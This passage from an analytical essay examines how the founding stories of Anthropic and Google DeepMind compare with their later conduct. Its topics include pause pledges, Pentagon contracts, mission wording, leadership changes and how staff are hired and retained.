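Delaying Claude fitted Anthropic's apparent strategy at the time, which was to stay close to the most advanced AI without advancing it. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which it presented as a frontier model. Critics accused the company of breaking a promise, saying its leaders had given early investors and employees the impression that it would release only "second-best" models.

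It is hard to establish what anyone promised. Some people remember Anthropic's staff saying this in 2022, while others in the same circles had never heard of it before Claude 3 came out. The best public evidence is Amodei's remark in March 2022 that Anthropic only needed to be close to the frontier. That describes a plan, which a company can change, but some people may have invested or taken jobs because of it, and they could understandably have heard a commitment.

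Whatever the founders promised, Anthropic's strategy changed. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), Shaya Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic and resigned that year, described three stages. Anthropic at first wasn't sure it should do research on AI capabilities at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and finally came to believe that pushing the frontier forward was desirable. Zarkesh joined in October 2024, so presumably knows about the early stages only from others. But the third stage appears in Anthropic's prospectus. By Mowshowitz's reading, the company's core business plan is to have AI build better AI, and it told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed.

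Anthropic held Claude back in 2022 because it feared that a release would make other labs hurry. It now presents investors with a plan to move faster than those labs, which is nearly the reverse of its earlier reasoning.

### The pledge to pause

In 2023 Anthropic made a written commitment, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which is easier to check than a private conversation. The policy sets out how the company will handle the dangers of increasingly capable models. The newsletter Memorandum describes the original version as a hard pledge never to train more capable models unless Anthropic could first guarantee that adequate safety measures were in place.

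Anthropic replaced the pledge in February 2026. According to Memorandum, the company would now pause only if it was leading the field and there was a material risk of catastrophe. Independent evaluators noted that these conditions would be much harder to meet. Anthropic would no longer have to stop if it found a serious danger while a rival was ahead.

Neither version would have required the delay in 2022. Both are about dangerous models, whereas Anthropic's staff had worried about how other labs would react to a model that was probably not very dangerous in itself. The company's formal commitments therefore never included the kind of restraint described in the story.

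Anthropic can still claim to have learned something from 2022. Holding Claude back made sense only while no competitor had released anything similar, and once ChatGPT was out, keeping Claude private could do little to slow anyone down. A policy of pausing only when Anthropic leads follows the same logic. But when several labs are close, they can each believe they aren't leading, and then none of them pauses.

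The current policy has one significant safeguard against this. Amodei and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. But Sharma points out that both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the decision if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other AI systems create much of the risk anyway. This makes it harder to use a rival's recklessness as an automatic excuse. A refusal by the board or the trust would be better evidence of restraint, but neither has ever refused.

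Tech Trenches says that it can't see inside Anthropic and relies on dates, comparing when the pledge ended with the rise in the company's value. The timing suggests that money was the reason but doesn't establish it. Anthropic may really have concluded that no one would be safer if it alone stopped. But that conclusion was also the profitable one, so outsiders would need to see the internal arguments to know how much weight each consideration had.

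### The refusal of military uses

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is probably better evidence of its willingness to make sacrifices for a principle than its decision to hold back Claude in 2022. The company wanted assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1 on September 25, 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) describes the company's attempt to reverse the ruling.

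The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explained in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority had accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was itself a security risk. But in August a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

Estimating this cost, unlike that of the 2022 delay, does not require guessing what might have happened. A hostile government imposed it, and Anthropic could see at least part of it coming. *Form S-1* lists the Pentagon among the risks to the business. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay from June 2026, argues that Anthropic is not hypocritical, because it had paid "a real and continuing price" for one of its safety positions that spring.

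Amodei's discomfort with military work also seems to have begun before Anthropic existed, and so not as a way to promote Claude. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) quotes an opinion piece he wrote in March 2003 for *The California Tech*, a student newspaper, in which he warned scientists against becoming "amoral technicians" who operate the "machines of war".

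But Anthropic's willingness to lose a customer over how its models might be used doesn't show that it would delay its next model and risk falling behind. The refusal may also have helped Anthropic by appealing to recruits and customers who dislike surveillance. Still, it makes the general claim that Anthropic will make sacrifices for its principles more believable.

On June 12, 2026, the federal government ordered Anthropic to suspend its two most powerful models, which were still unavailable when *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* appeared. The essay distinguishes this suspension from the kind of pause Amodei promised, which Anthropic would choose itself and apply to its next model rather than to models it had already built. To a customer, the suspension might still look the same as a pause for safety.

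### Two delays and a call to slow down

Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed the initial training of a new frontier model by more than a month to improve its protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Companies have legal reasons to be accurate in a prospectus. But Anthropic also had a commercial interest in keeping competitors from stealing its main product, so it may have delayed training even if it cared little about safety.

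Anthropic waited longer with Mythos. Replying to critics in October 2026, Amodei said the company had held the model back for four months, according to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026). He also cited its decision to turn away companies under Chinese control. Both decisions presumably cost Anthropic sales. But some very large companies had access to Mythos during the delay, and according to Fortune, holding it back could pay off in the long run. In 2022, Anthropic had no obvious way to profit from waiting.

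In September 2026 Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asking the industry to slow down. He wrote that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, "while building it too fast is reckless". Anthropic had tried to find a middle way. That month The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026) cited three unnamed people who said the company was considering releasing a new model to counter the momentum of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

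The two are compatible, strictly speaking. Someone can support a higher tax on everyone without paying extra voluntarily, and Amodei was asking for a rule that would apply to all the labs. A company can also consider a release without rushing it. But according to the report, a competitor's success mattered a great deal to a decision about timing, and Amodei later said business pressure would not set Anthropic's pace.

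Anthropic seems unwilling to slow down alone. This is hard to reconcile with the 2022 story, in which it did act alone and which Amodei considers admirable. But the story also explains why he might not want to act alone again. Anthropic waited, OpenAI didn't, and the race began anyway, so one could reasonably conclude that restraint works only if everyone practices it. Amodei tells the story mainly to show what kind of company Anthropic is, and people who hear it that way may expect a similar sacrifice in the future, even though he has good reasons not to make one.

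An agreement would need competitors who want one. Sam Altman told a conference in November that the race between the labs was "a bad thing" and that the moment called for more caution. If he and Amodei both mean this, the main obstacle is that neither wants to wait while the other goes ahead.

### The MisAnthropic Statement

The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published the MisAnthropic Statement, which calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) names among the signatories the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel Prize-winning economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and the law professors Lawrence Lessig and Laurence Tribe. Max Tegmark, who campaigns for more caution about AI, also signed the statement, as did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI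 as fast as possible.

The signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that it could escape human control. They also accuse it of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, staff and the public. In an accompanying announcement, the Center added that Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause on its own and had lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

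Anthropic's own documents support much of the first charge, since the company warned investors about the dangers of AI and told them its business depended on AI improving itself. Anthropic can reply that someone will build such systems anyway and that it would build them more carefully. Whether that is hypocrisy or a sad necessity depends on the founders' argument for starting the company. The charge about the pause is largely correct.

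The charge about lobbying is less clear. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a leaked bill that Anthropic drafted. Mowshowitz thought it was stronger than a rival federal bill in some ways and weaker in others, and he wasn't sure it was better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden a lot of state law. This suggests that Anthropic wanted regulation on terms that suited it, which is a milder criticism than the Center's.

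The range of signatories shows that distrust of Anthropic isn't limited to one faction. They don't all agree about what Anthropic should do, and Tegmark and Verdon disagree about whether it should go slower. Some signatories, such as xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin, also have connections to competitors.

Amodei had already given much of the company's answer in October, when he defended the race to the top by listing decisions such as the Mythos delay. He added his promise at Nasdaq the day after the statement came out. The list is a better reply than the story about 2022, because the decisions are recent and Anthropic had a great deal to lose when it made them. Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic sometimes made substantial sacrifices to do admirable things and at other times did "deeply disappointing" things.

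Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said the signatories all saw the danger of a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". Zarkesh makes nearly the same criticism from inside the company, but more sympathetically, believing that Anthropic's founders were sincere and that its employees are unusually altruistic. People who think their company is more likely than its rivals to do good have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes compromises on safety easier to justify. Zarkesh was disturbed that any decision that might make Anthropic fall behind needed such a strong case.

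## DeepMind's mission to solve intelligence

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started DeepMind in London in 2010, when hardly anyone else was openly trying to build AGI. Their mission was to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else. DeepMind's founding story has no opponent, unlike those of OpenAI, whose founders wanted to keep AGI out of Google's sole control, and Anthropic, whose founders left colleagues they did not trust.

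By solving intelligence, Hassabis meant working out how the brain learns and writing software that could teach itself by similar methods. He meant "everything else" almost literally. Hodson's 2019 article *DeepMind and Google* reports that he expected AGI to master subjects from cancer and climate change to macroeconomics. Solving intelligence first makes sense if people solve problems by being intelligent, because a lab that creates more intelligence then helps every field at once. By this argument, an ambitious scientist should work on intelligence before cancer.

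It is hard to show that a lab has broken a promise to solve intelligence, because a lab that has not yet succeeded may only need more time or more computers. By contrast, OpenAI called itself a nonprofit, and outsiders could see when it added a business.

Hassabis has often compared DeepMind to the Apollo program, which makes heavy spending on one distant goal sound reasonable. But it was obvious when Apollo had succeeded, while there is no agreement on what would count as solving intelligence. The US government also funded Apollo to beat the Soviet Union, so the comparison implies a rival, which DeepMind's own story lacks.

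### From chess to the Nobel Prize

The stories told about DeepMind's mission are mostly about Hassabis. He learned chess at four, and at 13 he was the second-best player in the world for his age. As a teenager he wrote *Theme Park*, a video game that sold 15 million copies. In 1997 he told a Japanese board-game master that he would one day build a program to beat the best human Go player. He then ran a game studio and earned a doctorate in neuroscience before founding DeepMind.

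Hassabis says that as a boy, at a chess tournament in Liechtenstein, he resigned a long game that he could have drawn. He recalls looking around the hall and wondering whether so many clever people should be working on something more useful, such as curing diseases. The story fits neatly with the second step of the mission, but nobody can check what he was thinking at the time.

Hindsight has probably made Hassabis's career look more planned than it was. His studio, Elixir, released a cut-down version of its most ambitious game to lukewarm reviews, and he closed the studio in 2005. Charles Matthews, who taught Hassabis Go at Cambridge, told Hodson that he thought Hassabis had started Elixir simply to get management experience, which makes a failed business look like preparation for DeepMind. Fast Company Middle East's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis on the long game of AI* counts a program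 he wrote in 1988 to play the board game Othello as his first achievement in AI.

AlphaGo, the program that fulfilled the plan from 1997, beat the champion Lee Sedol in Seoul in 2016. It learned partly by playing against itself, with a reward for winning. Hodson reports that 280 million people watched and that experts had not expected such a result for another decade. Many people had thought that Go required intuition, so the match made the first step of the mission look achievable. It did less to make the second step look achievable, because Go, unlike climate change, has fixed rules and a definite winner, and a program can easily practice it millions of times.

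AlphaFold is the best example of the second step in DeepMind's mission, using AI to solve other problems. Proteins are chains of chemical units that fold into complicated shapes, and working out one shape by experiment can take years. AlphaFold predicts the shape from the sequence of units. It beat its competitors at the CASP protein-structure prediction contest in 2018, and DeepMind introduced a much better version in 2020. DeepMind later released more than 200 million predicted structures for free. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work, and David Baker of the University of Washington received the other half for designing new proteins.

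These successes also helped DeepMind inside Google. DeepMind lost £282 million in 2017 and spent £200 million on staff. It billed other Alphabet companies £54 million, partly for software that made Google's data centers cheaper to cool, though some insiders told Hodson that DeepMind exaggerated the savings. Hodson thought good publicity gave DeepMind leverage over its owner. AlphaGo's victory gave executives at the parent company the reason they needed to keep funding DeepMind.

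#### The books and films

DeepMind cooperated with most of the popular accounts of its history. Greg Kohs filmed inside the company for two documentaries, *AlphaGo* (2017) and *The Thinking Game* (2024), and Google DeepMind released the second for free on its YouTube channel. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby spoke with Hassabis for more than thirty hours for *The Infinity Machine*, a history of DeepMind published in March 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, where Mallaby is a fellow. He also interviewed Hassabis's rivals and an estranged co-founder. But Hassabis refused several interview requests from Hodson, and most of Hodson's 25 sources spoke anonymously.

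Mallaby's access gave him details that nobody else had, but it also means that much of the evidence about Hassabis's motives comes from Hassabis. Mallaby concluded that Hassabis's goal was "scientific enlightenment, not money or power". *Book review*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, calls the book a very good history but describes a tension between Hassabis's view of himself as a pure scientist and his identification with Ender Wiggin, the boy in a science-fiction novel who plays a pivotal role between two intelligent species, which requires some power.

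In another review, *Book Review*, millicosm jokes that the book has three protagonists, all of them Hassabis: the gamer, the scientist and the visionary. The description fits most accounts of DeepMind, which give much less attention to Legg, Suleyman and the hundreds of researchers who did the work, and to Google, which paid for it.

### The terms of the sale

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for about $600 million. According to Hodson, Hassabis did not need to sell, because the company had plenty of cash and he had sketched a plan to pay for research by designing games. But Google could offer far more money and computing power, and he spent much of 2013 negotiating terms that would let DeepMind use them without giving up control.

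One condition was that "no technology coming out of DeepMind will be used for military or intelligence purposes", according to Hassabis, whom Turner quotes in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*. Neither company has published the agreement, so we don't know what the clause said, whether it had an end date, or who could enforce it.

The other condition concerned AGI. A person familiar with the deal told Hodson that both companies had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, under which a panel called the Ethics Board would control any core AGI technology that DeepMind created. Another source said that all three founders sat on the board. DeepMind would not answer detailed questions about it, and Google never named the members.

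It is still unclear what the board did, if anything. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Elon Musk describes a safety council that met at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, in 2015. Musk was a member and came away thinking it was useless. He co-founded OpenAI that December. The council may have been separate from the panel that Hodson described, since it would have been odd to give outsiders like Musk legal control of Google's technology. Either way, nobody has reported DeepMind's ethics board stopping Google from doing anything.

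DeepMind's health division had a publicly visible oversight body, a panel of independent reviewers that Suleyman set up when DeepMind began working with patient records from British hospitals. In November 2018 Google announced that it would take over the division's main product. The panel had no power to keep itself in place through a reorganization by the parent company, and it was disbanded soon after the announcement.

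The founders also tried to get stronger protection for DeepMind as a whole. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2021 that they had negotiated with Google for years over an independent legal structure, possibly one like a nonprofit's. Google ended the talks that spring. The founders had argued that no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they hoped to build, which was almost exactly the argument OpenAI's founders had made against Google in 2015.

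Hassabis has since told his biographer, in remarks that Turner quotes, that he first wanted to ensure safety "in a way that would be trustless", meaning without depending on anyone's good faith. He later decided to build "real trust" instead, so that he would be included in the discussion when a safety question came up. That may have been sensible once Google had refused the alternative. But his account makes a failed negotiation sound like a lesson he had learned, and relying on trust leaves outsiders with nothing to inspect.

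### The merger and the turn to products

Google ran DeepMind as a separate company within Alphabet for nine years. Google had another AI laboratory, Google Brain, which worked more closely with its products. In April 2023 Google merged the two as Google DeepMind, with Hassabis in charge. In *Google DeepMind*, Pichai and Hassabis told employees that the change would speed up progress and help make AI safer. In *Inside Google's big AI shuffle*, an interview with Hassabis that summer, Patel put more weight on ChatGPT's popularity and the threat from Microsoft in search.

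The merger gave Hassabis a much larger lab but ended the separation he had negotiated. The new lab's main job was to build Gemini, the family of models behind Google's chatbot and many of its other products. In June 2025 Google appointed Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief technology officer, to a new post as chief AI architect, and he moved from London to California. According to Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025), he would report to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, in the new post and continue to report to Hassabis in his existing one.

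*Demis Hassabis says Google DeepMind had to return to its startup roots* (2026) describes an interview in which Hassabis presented the period after the merger as a return to working like a startup. The merged lab may well have become faster and less academic, but in its actual startup years DeepMind had no parent company and no products. His account is a good example of rhetorical history because it presents the end of DeepMind's independence as a return to its origins.

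### Science as the reason for the rest

The mission has served as a reason for selling to Google, for keeping research private and for building commercial products. The argument is roughly this:

1. Solving intelligence will do more for science than anything else a lab could work on.
2. It takes more money and computing power than universities or ordinary startups can provide.
3. A company like Google will provide them.
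4. Google will keep doing so only if the lab also makes products that people use.
5. Therefore, making those products serves science.

The argument is much like OpenAI's case for taking investors' money, except that DeepMind's leaders can point to AlphaFold. Biologists all over the world use it, and Google paid for the researchers who developed it while DeepMind was losing hundreds of millions of pounds. AlphaFold is good evidence that a rich company can fund science patiently.

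AlphaFold is weaker evidence for the rest of the argument, because it is a specialized system for predicting the shapes of molecules, and DeepMind built it without having solved intelligence first. Its researchers did use methods from general AI research, so the two kinds of work are connected. But general models solving scientific problems that nobody had designed them for would better support the case for solving intelligence first.

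DeepMind said in 2020 that training AlphaFold had taken the equivalent of 100 to 200 graphics processors for a few weeks, which it called relatively modest. The system learned from a public archive of protein structures that other scientists, many with government money, had spent decades determining. Baker won his half of the Nobel Prize for work he did at a university. The short version of the story, in which a company solved a problem that had defeated biologists, omits how much the biologists contributed.

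The dates matter most for the fourth premise. DeepMind developed the version of AlphaFold that won the prize before the merger, when it had few products and considerable freedom. If one success can support any way of running a lab, this one supports the arrangement that Google ended in 2023. It doesn't show that a lab busy with a chatbot will produce similar work, though Gemini's revenue may pay for such work in future, and a lab that earned nothing might not have survived for long.

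DeepMind's justification for secrecy has also changed. In 2019 some researchers complained to Hodson that they needed layers of internal approval to submit a paper. DeepMind thought it had to be careful not to scare the public with the prospect of AGI. By April 2025, when the *Financial Times* reported that the lab was holding back some papers on generative AI for six months, the concern was competition. AlphaFold also became less open. DeepMind published the code for the 2020 version, but at first withheld it for AlphaFold 3, which it described in May 2024. After many scientists objected, it released the AlphaFold 3 code that November for noncommercial use. Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company that Hassabis started within Alphabet in 2021, had helped develop AlphaFold 3 and had an obvious interest in keeping some advantage from it.

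### Weapons and surveillance

The commitments on military use came from the 2014 sale and two statements in 2018, not from the mission, which does not mention weapons. In 2018 DeepMind and Hassabis signed a public pledge to "neither participate in nor support" the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person deciding. Google also published AI principles that year that ruled out weapons, as well as surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms".

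On February 4, 2025, Hassabis and James Manyika, another Google executive, announced new principles without those two prohibitions. They argued that democracies should lead AI development and that companies and governments that shared democratic values should work together. Hassabis said in a later interview that "nothing's changed about our principles". He may have meant that Google would still weigh benefits against harms as it always had. But Google had removed the prohibitions, which were the part of the principles that an outsider could check.

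In April 2026, Google amended a contract with the Pentagon to allow classified work, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* reports that the terms let the Pentagon use Google's models for "any lawful governmental purpose". Anthropic had refused similar terms two months earlier.

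This deal is hard to reconcile with the condition that Hassabis described in 2014, since Google DeepMind develops Gemini. Perhaps the condition lapsed, or the two companies dropped it during the merger, or it never covered as much as his summary suggests. Google has not explained. It is less clear whether the deal conflicts with the 2018 pledge. Allowing any lawful use isn't the same as helping to build an autonomous weapon, but Google gave up the means of preventing such a use, and the signatories had also promised not to support such weapons.

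#### What the protesters appealed to

Some staff objected well before the Pentagon deal. In August 2024, *Time* reported that about 200 people at Google DeepMind, around 5 percent of the lab, had signed a letter asking Google to end its military contracts. They argued that such work went against the lab's mission statement and Google's AI principles. Google removed the relevant principles six months later.

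Alex Turner, a research scientist, made the most detailed appeal to the original terms. In early 2026 he wrote a 25-page proposal with contract language that would have allowed military work but restricted autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. He sent it to Hassabis, who passed it to policy staff. Junior staff reviewed it, but senior staff never replied. Turner learned of the deal from a group chat at 11:45 p.m. and left the company in June. He wrote that Google DeepMind had broken "its founding promise".

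Turner's date is slightly off, because the promise was made when DeepMind was sold, not when it was founded. But the mistake, if it is one, suggests that some people at the lab considered the limit on military work part of DeepMind's identity, although few of them can have seen the contract.

Turner also challenged Hassabis's reason for preferring trust to binding rules. Turner argued that Hassabis was involved in the decision and the employees who objected still won no binding concessions. Turner admits that Hassabis may have prevented something worse. Outsiders cannot tell whether he did, which is the weakness of a safeguard that depends on private influence. Before the deal, managers had asked staff for the same kind of trust. One researcher told Transformer that senior management had repeatedly insisted Google would not give in to the Pentagon's demands. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer,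 said the main response to workers' concerns had been to encourage them to trust the leadership to sign good contracts, according to The Next Web.

Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist at DeepMind, appealed to Google's past rather than DeepMind's. In a post quoted by IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*, he complained that the deal violated Google's old motto, "don't be evil". Liguori eventually rejected the second step of the mission. She had joined in 2023 because DeepMind seemed a "dream company" with an "aura" of research, and she worked on using AI to route power through the electrical grid. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that when she resigned in October 2026, she told colleagues that AI could help decarbonize grids only in a "fantasy world".

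Nolan (2026) reports in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* that staff in Britain voted in May to form a union over the military contracts. The union would be the first at a frontier AI lab. It could bargain for written terms, so staff would need to rely less on trust. The people who resigned or spoke publicly are still a small part of the lab, and others may support military work or not think it is their decision.

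### From "solve" to "build"

The official wording has become broader over time. Hodson found the original two-step mission still in use in 2019. A Medley of Potpourri (2023) quotes a more technical goal that DeepMind's website once gave, which was to combine machine learning with neuroscience to build "powerful general-purpose learning algorithms". By 2022 the company's slogan was about solving intelligence "to advance science and benefit humanity", a more modest aim that replaced the boast about solving everything else.

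After the merger, the mission became to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity. This wording added "responsibly" and replaced "solve" with "build". Solving intelligence would be a scientific result that a lab could fail to achieve, whereas almost any AI company could claim to be building AI for people's benefit, for example by offering a popular chatbot. In early 2026, Google DeepMind's website mentioned science alongside transforming work and serving "diverse communities".

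Hassabis still makes the two-step promise, though it is less prominent in the lab's official mission. In a July 2026 essay quoted in *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age*, he predicted that AGI would help to discover drugs, clean energy sources and new materials, perhaps to the point where resources no longer limited human progress.

### Who leads the lab now

On August 5, 2026, Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Kavukcuoglu now leads the lab as a senior vice president and reports to Pichai, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026).

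In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, their messages to staff, Pichai and Hassabis explained the change as a way to free Hassabis for larger questions about AGI. Hassabis wrote that he felt AGI was "close at hand" and wanted time to influence what happened next. Outsiders were more inclined to see a demotion or a sign of trouble. Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late, and several senior researchers had left. The entrepreneur Dan Shipper, quoted in Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026), offered a third explanation, that Google needed to catch up in coding while Hassabis cared more about research that served his long-term goal.

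These explanations can all be partly true. Hassabis wrote that Gemini had been in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and others "for a while", so the announcement probably formalized a shift that had begun by 2025. Constantin (2026), in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*, described the change as moving power away from London, where Hassabis had always insisted that DeepMind stay. Some staff thought the lower title of Kavukcuoglu's post meant the lab had lost more influence within Google.

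In the same message, Hassabis called the lab "the AI engine room of Google" and praised the Gemini app's 950 million monthly users. He also wrote that the most important use of AI should be to improve human health, and that it was time for AI to "prove its unequivocal value to the world". He planned to spend more time on this at Isomorphic Labs, which he had previously worked on in a "second workday" that began around 10 p.m. Kavukcuoglu therefore now leads the first step of the mission, developing general models, while Hassabis leads the second by looking for cures at a different company.

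Other people associated with the best-known stories have left. Jumper went to Anthropic, Nolan reports in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026). David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, had already left in January to start a company that aims to build superintelligence. He told friends he wanted to get back to the "awe and wonder of solving the hardest problems in AI", according to Fortune's *Google DeepMind AI researcher David Silver leaves to found AI startup* (2026).

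## How the stories reach staff and what staff do with them

Few current employees of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind took part in the events in their company's stories. The rest heard about them from recruiters, chief executives or colleagues. Outsiders know more about how the stories spread at Anthropic than at the other two labs, because former employees have described it and journalists took a great interest in the company before it sold shares to the public.

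### The culture interview

Every candidate for a job at Anthropic has a culture interview with an employee nominated for the task. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on these interviews, one applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. Another wrote on Blind, an anonymous workplace site, that they had admitted they would not be happy, and that the interviewer "didn't seem to like that answer". A recruiter told one engineer that only a small percentage of applicants got through unscathed, according to The Information, a technology news site. Recruiters also ask former colleagues and friends of many candidates about the candidates' character.

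The stock question resembles the story about holding back Claude in 2022, except that the candidate is now one of the people who would lose money. Someone who has never heard the story can work out from the question what Anthropic's leaders want the company to be. The interview may also shape the culture more than any story does, since Schein lists choosing whom to hire among his primary embedding mechanisms.

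But interviewers hear only what candidates say. Some candidates pay thousands of dollars for coaching, and anyone who reads Blind can learn the question in advance. Two former employees told Axios that interviewers didn't ask it in the past, and posts on Blind mention it from 2025. Anthropic seems to have added it as its shares became valuable, when candidates had the most reason to prepare a good answer.

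As part of his "race to the top", Dario Amodei asks new recruits to tell a story of their own by explaining to the labs they turned down why they chose Anthropic. *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned* (Fore, 2026) quotes him as saying that after five such conversations "the other company gets really sick of it". The request probably affects the recruits too. Once they have put a moral reason for joining into words and defended it to someone who wanted to hire them, they may find it harder to doubt.

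### Talks, memos and essays

Every two weeks Amodei gives a talk that employees call a "Dario Vision Quest". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei spends 40% of his time on culture*, describes him speaking to the company for an hour, with a three- or four-page document, about products, geopolitics and the AI industry. A large part of the staff attends. Between talks he answers questions on Slack, and he says he spends a third or more of his time on the company's culture.

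Schein would class the stories in these talks as a secondary mechanism and Amodei's attention as a primary one. Employees can see that he spends much of his week explaining what the company is for. He also spends money on it. Z Finance reports that economists inside Anthropic have modeled how the "singularity", a hypothetical point when AI begins improving too fast to predict what follows, would affect American output and unemployment.

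The talks seem to be more about the future than the founding. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes a *Washington Post* article that lists beliefs people at the company treat as obvious, including that AI will inevitably surpass humans and that the United States must limit China's AI development. The argument for starting Anthropic also begins with the premise that powerful AI is inevitable. So every two weeks, staff may hear less of the founding story than of the premise that makes the founding look sensible, and employees who accept that premise have little need for the story.

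Amodei also writes long essays for the public, which his employees presumably also read. One of them, *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), calls the arrival of powerful AI a "rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable" and warns against thinking about AI's risks in a quasi-religious way. Amodei may have had his own reputation in mind, because an Anthropic investor has compared him to a religious leader, and a hiring manager once texted a rejected candidate that the culture interview was partly an "are you ready for the cult" interview.

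The comparison isn't very informative, since people make it about most companies with strong shared beliefs. Leaders apparently tell employees the same things about the danger of AI that they tell the public. In a 2022 memo to his staff that came out in court records, Amodei put the chance that AGI would destroy or permanently stunt humanity at 20 to 30 percent. Anthropic had no product to promote at the time. When the journalist Kevin Roose visited the company in 2023, he found dread a dominant theme. In a passage quoted by Willison, Roose compared himself to a food writer at a fashionable restaurant where the kitchen staff wanted to talk only about food poisoning. But Ben Mann told Roose that he was "actually not too concerned".

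### Paying people to follow the Charter

OpenAI once tied pay to its founding principles. The journalist Karen Hao published a report in February 2020 after spending three days at its office. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020) summarizes her findings that employees' pay depended partly on how well they adhered to the Charter and that Greg Brockman recited the document "like scripture". Pay is another of Schein's primary mechanisms, so one might expect tying it to the Charter to have worked better than retelling the story of 2015.

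It is unclear what managers could have been measuring. The Charter is about AGI, and Hao recalls in Big Think's *The chaos inside OpenAI* that people used to joke that every employee would define AGI differently. If they were right, managers may have rewarded people for speaking well about the mission. Hao also found a gap between what OpenAI said publicly and how it operated in private. The pay policy evidently did not prevent this gap, and may have made it harder to see by giving everyone a reason to sound committed.

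By 2026, stock was probably a much stronger signal to staff than anything a manager said about the Charter, because employees paid in stock gain when the company's value rises. Fore (2026), in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*, reported that this average was the highest for any technology startup in history. OpenAI then had about 4,000 employees.

### Explaining the company to its model

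Anthropic also tells its AI model why the company exists. In January 2026 it published a new constitution for Claude, a long document about how the model should behave and why, which it uses in training. In the constitution, Anthropic gives the founders' main argument for building powerful AI themselves and calls the decision a calculated bet. It also concedes that a wiser and better coordinated civilization would probably develop AI more cautiously and with less commercial pressure, a point missing from the short version of its founding story.

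Anthropic writes in the constitution that Claude's work matters to the company's commercial success, which in turn matters to the mission, but that it does not want Claude to value that success for its own sake. It would be difficult to ask the same of employees who own shares. The document may still influence them, because somebody had to write the argument carefully enough to train a model on it, and because an employee who asks Claude why Anthropic builds something it considers dangerous will probably get a version of the company's own answer.

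### Belief, selection and money

Suppose an Anthropic researcher spends an extra month testing a model because she thinks a careless release could be disastrous. The founding story may have persuaded her of this, or she may have believed it for years, and Anthropic may have hired her for that reason. Most of its early employees came from the AI safety community, so they would probably have been cautious wherever they worked.

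According to Moneycontrol's *Anthropic News* (2026), Amodei attributes Anthropic's retention mostly to hiring. He says employees stay because the company has rejected very talented candidates who lacked the qualities it wanted. He also says that two people who quit came back within two weeks and apologized, though two cases are weak evidence. If he is right about hiring, selection may matter more for retention than stories do.

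The venture capital firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that about 80 percent of Anthropic's hires were still there after two years, compared with 78 percent at Google DeepMind and 67 percent at OpenAI. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI fits the idea that a story about trustworthy leaders keeps people from leaving. But DeepMind did almost as well with a very different story and a parent company that its founders had tried to restrain. Anthropic's shares were also rising quickly, and employees with unsold shares have a good reason to stay whatever they believe.

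Money can make people leave as well. At least nine senior people left OpenAI in about a year around 2024, and many observers took the departures as a sign of disapproval of the company's direction. Sherwood News pointed out that long-serving employees had been able to sell shares that February at a far higher valuation than when they joined. The Stanford studies suggested that long-serving staff would leave when a company broke its founder's deal. The departures fit that explanation and the share sale equally well, because the longest-serving employees usually had the most valuable shares.

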